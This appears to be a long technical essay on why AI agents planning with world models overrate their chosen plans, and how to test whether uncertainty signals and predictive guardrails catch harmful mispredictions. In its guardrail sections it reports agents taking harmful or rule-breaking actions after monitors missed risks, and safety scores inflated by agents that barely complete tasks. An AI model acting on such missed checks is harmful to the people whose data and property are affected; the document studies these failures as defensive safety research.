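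A company could do something similar with full logs of past deletions. If the logs show that deleting an account usually also deletes two invoices, the agent can add 2,480 rows to its forecast. This correction works only while new databases follow the same deletion rules as the logged ones.

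## Does choosing the best-looking plan select for prediction errors?

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the best forecast. A plan can have the best forecast because it is good or because the world model overestimates it. The chosen plan's forecast therefore tends to be too optimistic, even if the model's forecasts are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value.

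Suppose an agent has to free up storage and compares deleting old accounts with archiving them. Deleting them would also lose the invoices, but the agent's world model doesn't predict this. The error makes deletion look like the better plan, when an accurate prediction would have ruled it out.

### How much better the winner looks

Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the forecast of each plan's value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each forecast is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest forecast. On average that forecast is about 2.5, so the chosen plan looks 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

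The table shows how this changes with the number of plans. The Laplace distribution has the same standard deviation as the normal one but produces large errors more often. In the last column, the model is exactly right about 99% of plans and greatly overestimates the other 1%, for example because it overlooks a loss.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, normal errors | Same, Laplace errors | Chance that the winner is a greatly overestimated plan |
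|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.8 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6.4 | over 99.9% |

With normal errors, the overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, N, and never exceeds √(2 ln N) standard deviations. With Laplace errors, it grows roughly in proportion to ln N. Rare, large errors are worst for a planner because a single one among the candidates is enough to determine which plan it chooses.

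Choosing the best-looking plan leads to less overestimation when the plans' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options with standard normal errors. If the options are equally good, the one that looks best is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested. Similar plans also tend to share their errors, so choosing among 100 variations on one idea is like choosing among fewer independent plans.

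### Accuracy on the chosen plan

In the last column, the model's predictions are correct for 99% of all candidate plans, but when the agent chooses from 100 candidates, they are correct for only 37% of the plans it carries out. Accuracy averaged over all candidates does not show this difference.

A detector helps less than its catch rate suggests. Suppose it flags 90% of the overestimated plans, and the planner discards every plan it flags. About one remaining plan in 1,000 is overestimated, so with 100 candidates the chance of choosing an overestimated plan falls from 63% to about 10%. With 1,000 candidates the chance rises back to 63%, which cancels the detector's benefit, and any overestimated plan the planner chooses is one the detector missed.

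Error bounds fail in the same way. Suppose a company sets a margin of 1.28 standard deviations because 90% of randomly chosen plans fall short of their forecasts by no more than that. If 100 plans are all worth zero and their errors are independent, the best-looking plan stays within the margin only if all 100 do, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, coverage fell from 90% to 55% when the policy changed. Here, the planner causes the shift by choosing the best-looking plan.

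Lower average error doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave several world models extra training and ran each planner's candidate plans in a simulator. In two cases, the training lowered prediction error by 23% each. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, this closed 57% of the gap between the plans the model chose and those it would have chosen using the real outcomes. The choices did not detectably improve when the task was moving a cube. The training on the cube task had mostly removed errors that shifted every candidate's predicted score equally, and such errors don't affect which plan is chosen.

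### Penalties and forbidden regions

Offline reinforcement learning is especially exposed to this problem, because the agent trains inside the model and can't correct its errors by acting. The standard remedy is to make uncertain plans look worse. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is an uncertainty estimate, and λ is a weight. The return of a policy is its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Yu and colleagues prove that for every policy:

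true return ≥ penalized return in the model

In the proof, the error in the model's predicted return is a sum over imagined steps. Each term is the difference in expected future reward between the predicted next state and the true one. If λu is at least as large as that difference at every step, subtracting λu gives an estimate that may be too low but cannot be too high.

The guarantee requires u to be at least the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, for every state and action. It then holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for whichever one the planner picks. The chosen policy should also do about as well as the one that produced the recordings, since the model is fairly accurate on the recorded states and actions and the penalty there is small.

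The theory can require a large penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is 99, so a distance of only 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". The method still beat the same kind of training without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets recorded from simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the largest gain was from 9.7 to 63.3. On the twelfth dataset, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7.

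*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead forbids uncertain regions. It counts a state-action pair as known only if the distance between the predicted and true distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. In the model, every other pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it keeps receiving a large negative reward. Cutting a rollout short without a penalty can hide later damage, but this negative reward makes a plan that reaches HALT look bad. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of stop, but with zero reward afterwards, so stopping looks bad only if continuing would have earned positive reward.

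If the model has the right starting states and rewards lie between −R and R, MOReL's guarantee for every policy is:

true return ≥ return in the pessimistic model − 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the last term is 19.8, about a fifth of the best possible return of 100. Even a tiny error in the known region therefore weakens the bound considerably.

The practical version treats a case as known if the predictions of four models lie within a tuned distance of each other, using agreement as a substitute for guaranteed accuracy. In simulated robot tasks, this kept the predicted return from substantially exceeding the real one. Without this check, policies often improved at first, then quickly got worse after a few hundred rounds of training in the model.

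If u only correlates with the error, the penalized value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the real value. Suppose one plan has a forecast of 10, a penalty of 2 and a real value of 9, while another has a forecast of 12, a penalty of 1 and a real value of 5. The penalized values are 8 and 11, so the planner picks the second plan, even though its real value is only 5. A penalty can rank most errors correctly and still fail this way, because the planner tends to select the plans with large overestimates and small penalties. If u is based on disagreement between models, a higher λ doesn't help with an error that all the models share, such as the missing invoices. MOReL's practical test would count the deletion as known.

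### Does more search widen the gap?

More search helps when the planner hasn't yet tried a good plan, but it can be useless or harmful when the model ranks a bad plan above a good one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these two failures by having the world model score a plan known to work. Their planner samples action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal, samples new ones near them and repeats. The table shows what happened when they made the search four times larger.

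| Task | World model | Successes, normal search | Successes, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block (96 trials) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| Pushing a block (96 trials) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Robot-arm tasks (112 trials) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Robot-arm tasks (112 trials) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures at pushing the block, the model gave the working plan a lower cost than any plan the planner had tried. This never happened in its 67 failures on the robot-arm tasks. On those tasks, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 trials, but the rise in success from 27 to 34 could be chance.

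The goal measure itself was sound, separating successful arm movements from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the real final image. When computed from the predicted image, its AUROC was 0.54. On 168 new robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded movements for each task. Averaging the 30 movements solved 127 tasks, while letting the model pick one solved at most 87. Averaging also did better when only the object's final position counted.

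Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tracked the gap between the predicted and real distance to a goal during a single search. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, and the planner repeatedly adjusted its actions to reduce the predicted distance. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

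The search had also made the model's rankings useless. Predicted and real distances had a rank correlation of −0.03 among plans from the search, compared with 0.41 among recorded actions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on recorded movements to propose plans, and used the world model only to choose among them. Picking the best of 100 proposals this way gave a real distance of 20.2, which was better than any amount of adjustment had achieved.

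There is also good evidence for wider search. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, raised the success rate on a block-pushing task from 12.5% to 67.4% by searching more widely with the same model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, and the planner barely improved, so search was the limit in those tasks. But after Zhang and Li's wide search, the best-scoring plan succeeded no more often than one picked at random from the final candidates. The scores had guided the search to a good region but didn't help to choose among the plans in it.

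Planning again after each observation raised success further, from 77.1% to 91.0% in a maze task. Replanning corrects a bad choice only if the first step can be undone. A smaller search can also work as well as a larger one. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), a planner for the block task succeeded 96% of the time with either 2,400 or 9,000 candidates. A sensible rule is to increase the search only while real outcomes on test tasks keep improving, and to ignore further gains in the predicted score.

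Combining models reduces the errors they don't share. Lu and colleagues averaged the scores of three models and added a penalty for disagreement, which raised the success rate at pushing the block from 89.6% to 92.0%. With one model and three times as many candidates, the rate was 89.3%. But the gain is limited because models trained in the same way shared most of their errors. By the formula in the previous section, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the overestimate of the top-scoring of 100 equally good plans from 2.5 to 1.1 standard deviations, but only to 2.4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

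Most of the evidence for language models concerns choosing among answers or prompts rather than predicting consequences. Afrin and Shihab had up to five models grade 32 answers to each school mathematics problem and kept the answer with the highest average grade. Using five graders instead of one clearly reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer, but raised the share of correct choices by only about 3 percentage points. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent that was improving a prompt retested its best version, which scored 4.2 points lower than before.

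### Calibrating for the plan that won

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior expectation. If plans of this kind have an average value of m and a variance of τ², and the forecast f has an error variance of σ², the corrected estimate (assuming bell curves) is:

m + (f − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose 100 plans have true values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the forecast errors also have a variance of 1. The highest forecast is then 3.5 on average, but the true value of that plan averages about 1.8. The correction halves every forecast, so even the winner's corrected forecast matches its true value on average. When error variances differ between plans, the correction can also change which plan wins. A forecast of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1, while a forecast of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5.

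*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced bias and improved interval coverage in tests at Meta. An agent would need a realistic σ² for each forecast. If it used ensemble disagreement as σ², and that disagreement were as small as in Singh's experiment, the correction would barely change the forecasts.

The company can also calibrate conformal prediction on the plans its planner chooses. For each calibration task, it runs the whole planner, carries out only the chosen plan on a copy of the system, and records that plan's error. If new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks, the usual guarantee applies to the chosen plan. In the example with 100 equal plans, the 90% margin grows from 1.28 to about 3.1 standard deviations. The calibration is valid only for that planner, so the company has to repeat it after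 widening the search. Alternatively, it can score each task by the largest overestimate among all the candidate plans. This covers any choice from the same set, but the company has to carry out every candidate.

A bound that doesn't require running the planner can need far more data. Afrin and Shihab used the variance of the graders' errors on randomly drawn answers to derive such a bound for the best of K answers. With 80 pairs of answers, every bound was as wide as the grading scale allowed, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Their version for searches that react to earlier scores also assumes that the errors stay equally well behaved whatever came earlier in the search. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a long search breaks this assumption.

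A safeguard that takes less work is to evaluate the chosen plan again, using evidence that wasn't used to choose it. *Second Thoughts* (2026) does this inside a world model, by comparing the plan that the search found with repeated rollouts of the agent's usual behaviour. This shows whether the plan's advantage exceeds the random variation between rollouts, but any bias in the model remains. The trial deletion described earlier avoids that bias because its result doesn't come from the model.

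## How can one measure whether a signal catches the harmful mispredictions?

A company that wants to rely on a warning signal needs to know how many harmful mispredictions the signal would catch, and such mispredictions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful mispredictions. If a detector catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the other 9,980 actions, it raises 18 true alarms and 499 false ones, so only about one alarm in 29 is real.

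Accuracy is a poor measure here because this detector is right about 95% of the actions, while one that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.8%. The detector looks excellent by AUROC, which is 0.98 if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the detector's results at three thresholds, counting 100 hours for losing invoices and 1 hour for holding a command back, as before.

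| Share of other actions wrongly flagged | Harmful mispredictions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3% | 717 hours |
| 1% | 14.5 | 100 | 13% | 663 hours |
| 0.1% | 8.7 | 10 | 47% | 1,149 hours |

Without a detector, 2,000 hours would be lost, so a detector can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. The best threshold depends on the damage. If each loss took up 1,000 hours, the 5% threshold would lead to the fewest lost hours of the three. These figures assume that someone checks every alarm properly, but an employee who has just dismissed 28 false alarms may approve the next command without reading it.

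AUROC over all wrong predictions also weights harmless and harmful errors equally. If 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions are wrong, and a detector gives the 980 harmless errors the highest scores and the 20 harmful ones the lowest, its AUROC is 0.98 for errors in general but 0 for harmful mispredictions.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares how well a probe and three other signals detect faulty tool calls, and reports both average precision and AUROC. Average precision depends on how common the errors are, so a figure from a test with many errors doesn't carry over to a setting with few. The comparison leaves out cases without a tool call, which have no tool-call tokens to score. In a safety test, a harmful case that a signal can't score should count as a miss.

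### A test protocol

A direct test has five steps:

1. Before each action, save the agent's input, the proposed action, the prediction and the uncertainty score.
2. Run the action in a sandbox (a separate copy of the system) and log every change.
3. Compare the log with the prediction and mark the prediction as right or wrong.
4. If it was wrong, decide whether the difference did harm, without looking at the score.
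5. Using separate cases, set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of actions, such as 1%. Then report the share of harmful mispredictions it catches.

The log has to cover the whole database, because the reply "DELETE 1240" alone would make the prediction look right. The fourth step needs written rules for what counts as harm, such as the loss of any record the user didn't ask to delete. In the account deletion, the harm is the loss of the invoices, not the removal of the 1,240 accounts. If the world model had predicted that loss and the agent had gone ahead anyway, the decision would have been bad but the prediction correct, so an uncertainty score couldn't be expected to catch it.

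The sandbox must run every action, including those the detector doesn't flag. In the example, the detector leaves 9,483 actions unflagged, two of which are harmful mispredictions. A random check of 1,000 of them would miss both about 80% of the time. The sandbox also needs dummy versions of outside services, so that a test doesn't email real customers. Some harm appears only later, such as when a monthly billing program looks for the missing invoices, so the sandbox should keep running after the action.

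Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any rule that lets the score stop the agent during the test, because otherwise the score determines which outcomes the researchers see. They also recommend comparing each score with a simple baseline. In their experiments in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, they asked agents at every step for the probability that the task would succeed. For Llama 3.1 8B, this stated probability had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. A baseline that used only the step number reached 0.768. For Qwen3.5-9B, the stated probability reached 0.533 and the baseline 0.755.

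Recalibrating Llama's stated probabilities made them almost perfectly calibrated, with an average error below 0.001. But their AUROC was 0.498, because they were nearly the same in every case. A company that looked only at calibration would have ranked this score best of the four Lin and colleagues tested.

The baseline may use only what the agent knows at the time. In a test on questions that require several searches, adding the run's final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, because long runs usually failed. But the agent can't know the final length until the run ends. For database commands, a fair baseline is a rule that flags every deletion.

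Timing also matters, because a late warning may be useless. In ALFWorld, the agents' stated confidence in their action averaged about 0.85 at the first step that took them further from the goal. Among the runs with such a step, the agent got back to where it had been in about 60%, but usually after using up too many of its 50 steps, and only 8 to 10% succeeded. The protocol saves the score before the action because a score that falls only after the mistake can still predict failure well.

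### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose a detector catches all 60 harmful mispredictions in a test. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would have a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of the same result, so the test can't rule out a miss rate of about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, when a test of n harmful cases has no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses.

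At a rate of 20 harmful mispredictions per 10,000 actions, collecting 60 of them takes 30,000 actions, and collecting 300 takes 150,000. Smaller tests give imprecise estimates. If a detector catches 18 of 20 harmful mispredictions, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

These calculations assume independent cases. Sixty deletions that trigger the same cascade rule in the same database are closer to one case than to sixty. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole runs rather than single steps, and *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* resamples whole tasks.

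A company can get more harmful cases by planting them, for example by building test databases with many different cascade rules. It can then estimate the share of alarms that would be correct in normal use from the share of planted cases caught, the false alarm rate on ordinary commands, and the real frequency of harm. It shouldn't report the share of correct alarms from the test itself, because if half the test cases were harmful, 95% of the example detector's alarms would be right, compared with 3% in normal use. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of, which may be easier to detect than others.

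### High accuracy with missed risks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven language models as predictors of risk, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Their prediction method follows *SAFEPRED* (2026), a guardrail that forecasts the risks of an action before a computer-using agent takes it. They used recorded runs from two simulated settings, one for digital office tasks and the other for household tasks. Each model received the history so far, a proposed action and some safety rules, then predicted whether the action would break a rule, and which one.

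Models with high accuracy often had poor recall, meaning that they identified a small share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags 10 of them along with 10 safe ones, its accuracy is 95% but its recall is 20%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the model found the right reason for marking an action as risky. They took every action that either the model or the reference label marked as risky, and counted how often the two agreed on at least one broken rule. In the example, the model or the label marks 60 actions as risky, and the two can agree on at most ten, or 17%. The gap between accuracy and these stricter measures was especially clear in the household tasks when the model had only general safety advice or rules from other tasks. Giving it the full rules could improve recall without producing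 the highest accuracy, so a company that picked the most accurate setup might miss more risks.

The models also predicted risks at later steps, up to the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks. For several models, recall dropped markedly after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. With Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, recall was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever rules and prediction method the researchers used. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged later steps directly, and some models' recall partly recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

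Part of this drop may come from how the test defines a later risk. The model is given only the proposed action, so it must also predict what the agent will do afterwards. Each label also applies to a single step, so a model that predicts a violation at the third step when it happens at the fourth gets one false alarm and one miss. Its warning would still have been useful, because the decision to act depends mostly on whether harm will follow at all.

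*OSGuard* (2026) found similarly low recall for guardrails that judge the actions of computer-using agents. When a guardrail called DeAction labelled an action unsafe, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to do the same job, the figures were 77% and 48%.

A missed risk can also make an agent more confident. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The predictor gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In another case, a robot had to pour water near a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and returned instructions to switch off the strip first, but this was impossible. When the robot proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below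 the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The robot poured the water and failed the safety check.

### Safer behaviour without better predictions

Zhao and colleagues show that comparing how safely the agent behaves with and without the predictor can be misleading. They let the predictor block actions in the office tasks, then tampered with its output. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the agent is Qwen3.5-27B.

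| What the agent received | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanations replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

A higher safety score doesn't show that the agent's predictions were right. Reversed predictions gave the highest safety score, mainly because the agent got so little done. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, reversing the predictions produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

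The row with irrelevant text is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation and removed the numerical score but kept the predictor's original verdict on whether the action was risky. The guardrail could therefore still block the right actions. The result does show that the agent could score well on safety without a meaningful explanation.

Sandbox results didn't remove all violations either, partly because they cover only the action tested and not what the agent does next. Replacing normal predictions with sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but hardly changed the scores of Qwen and GLM-5.3-Flash.

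### What existing benchmarks measure

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 uncertainty methods on single mouse clicks, using four open models and four datasets. It also tests eight of the methods on three commercial models. A click is correct if it lands inside the target. The severity of a wrong click is its distance from the target's centre divided by the square root of the target's area. For example, a click 200 pixels from the centre of a button 100 pixels wide and 25 pixels high has a severity of 4.

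The method that was best at detecting wrong clicks was also best at ranking their severity in only 2 of the 16 combinations of open model and dataset, so the choice of method depends on whether a company wants to catch every error or mainly the large ones. The order of the methods was fairly similar across the open models and datasets (average rank correlation 0.705), but the order for one open model had an average correlation of only 0.08 with those for the commercial models, so a company also has to choose again for each model.

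Kumar and colleagues also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click, sized to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, one of the four datasets, the circles for the open models had radii of 833 to 1,547 pixels, so each could also contain many wrong buttons.

The distance in pixels between a click and its target doesn't measure harm. A click that misses "Download" by 30 pixels may land on "Delete", while one that misses by 800 pixels may land on an empty part of the screen. A click that hits its target can also be harmful if the agent has mispredicted what the button does. The benchmark doesn't cover such cases, and it has no sequences of actions.

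In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing consequence predictions. They asked language models about small grid worlds, chess positions, and records of real work in a computer terminal. The true state of each environment is known, so a program can label the answers without human judgment. In the grid worlds, the models sometimes had to predict the result of an action or what would happen next, such as which squares a flood would leave passable.

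These causal questions were much harder than questions about what the model could see. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of them wrong, compared with 0.4% of questions about visible objects. This difference doesn't show in its overall error rate of 5.0%. Kimi K2.6 had an overall error rate of 9.3% but got 47.4% of the causal questions wrong. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the causal questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

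In the terminal, the best models found causal questions easy, perhaps because many of these questions asked about the causes of past events. The hardest questions were those where the model should have said that the record didn't contain enough information. GPT-5.5 and o3 did best on these but still got 23.1% of them wrong. An agent that can't recognize missing information is likely to predict the effects of a deletion without asking for the table definitions. But HalluWorld tests only whether the model declines to answer, not a graded uncertainty score, and it counts an error about a harmless detail as much as one about a lost file.

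*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies a strictly proper scoring rule to the agent's stated chance of success at every step. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. One example is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a run has a 90% chance of success, stating 90% earns −0.33 on average, while stating 99% earns −0.47. The paper then takes a weighted average of the step scores over the run, with more weight on early steps. In a three-step run, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

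They tested this on 201 runs from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, where the model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibration changed AUROC by only −0.010 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats. An agent that weighs the probability of failure against its consequences would make very different decisions with the recalibrated forecasts. Even so, these forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than always stating the average success rate, so they were more realistic but still gave almost no information about which runs would succeed.

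They also show how unfinished runs can distort a test. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they excluded 192 of 500 runs because the agent produced malformed output. Of the other 308 runs, 145 reached the step limit before the outcome was known. These averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for completed runs, so leaving out the unfinished runs would probably remove many of the harder tasks. Raghu and colleagues' practical method scores them as failures. A test for harm should instead examine what each unfinished run had already changed, since an agent can delete the invoices and then run out of steps.

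Their target is the probability that the task succeeds, and the account deletion would count as a success if the check covered only the accounts. One could apply the same rules to the probability of harm, but the average score would barely distinguish good forecasts from useless ones. With 20 harmful cases in 10,000, a forecaster that always states a 0.2% chance of harm scores only 0.014 nats per action below a perfect one. Some of the rules they describe can give more weight to the probabilities at which decisions change. At the costs used above, the agent should hold back a command when the chance of damage exceeds 1%, so a company could put most of the weight near that value.

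### Does any benchmark score uncertainty on harmful mispredictions?

None of these benchmarks measures whether an uncertainty signal catches harmful mispredictions. Kumar and colleagues score uncertainty without scoring harm, and Zhao and colleagues score missed risks but not the uncertainty of the predictions that missed them. In a survey centered on 120 papers, Lin and colleagues found no public collection of agent runs that covers several fields and has a common procedure for comparing uncertainty scores. Such a collection would still need harm labels. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using the scores they tested as a safety check could create false assurance if the scores haven't been validated for the particular model and task.

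The opaque bottle experiment described earlier is the closest to the protocol above. It measured how often each calibrated shield allowed a spill and how often it allowed a harmless movement, although it used a predicted probability of spilling instead of a separate uncertainty score. Each shield allowed 7 spills in 50 trials, so the true rate could be between about 6% and 27%.

Zhao and colleagues' recorded runs could support a more direct test for language models. Each risky action that a predictor labeled safe is a wrong prediction about a possible harm. Researchers could estimate the uncertainty of every prediction, either by sampling it several times or by training a probe on an open model's activations. They could then flag the 1% of actions with the highest uncertainty and report how many of the missed risks were flagged. They would also need to separate serious harm from minor rule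 violations, because the benchmark's risk labels cover both.
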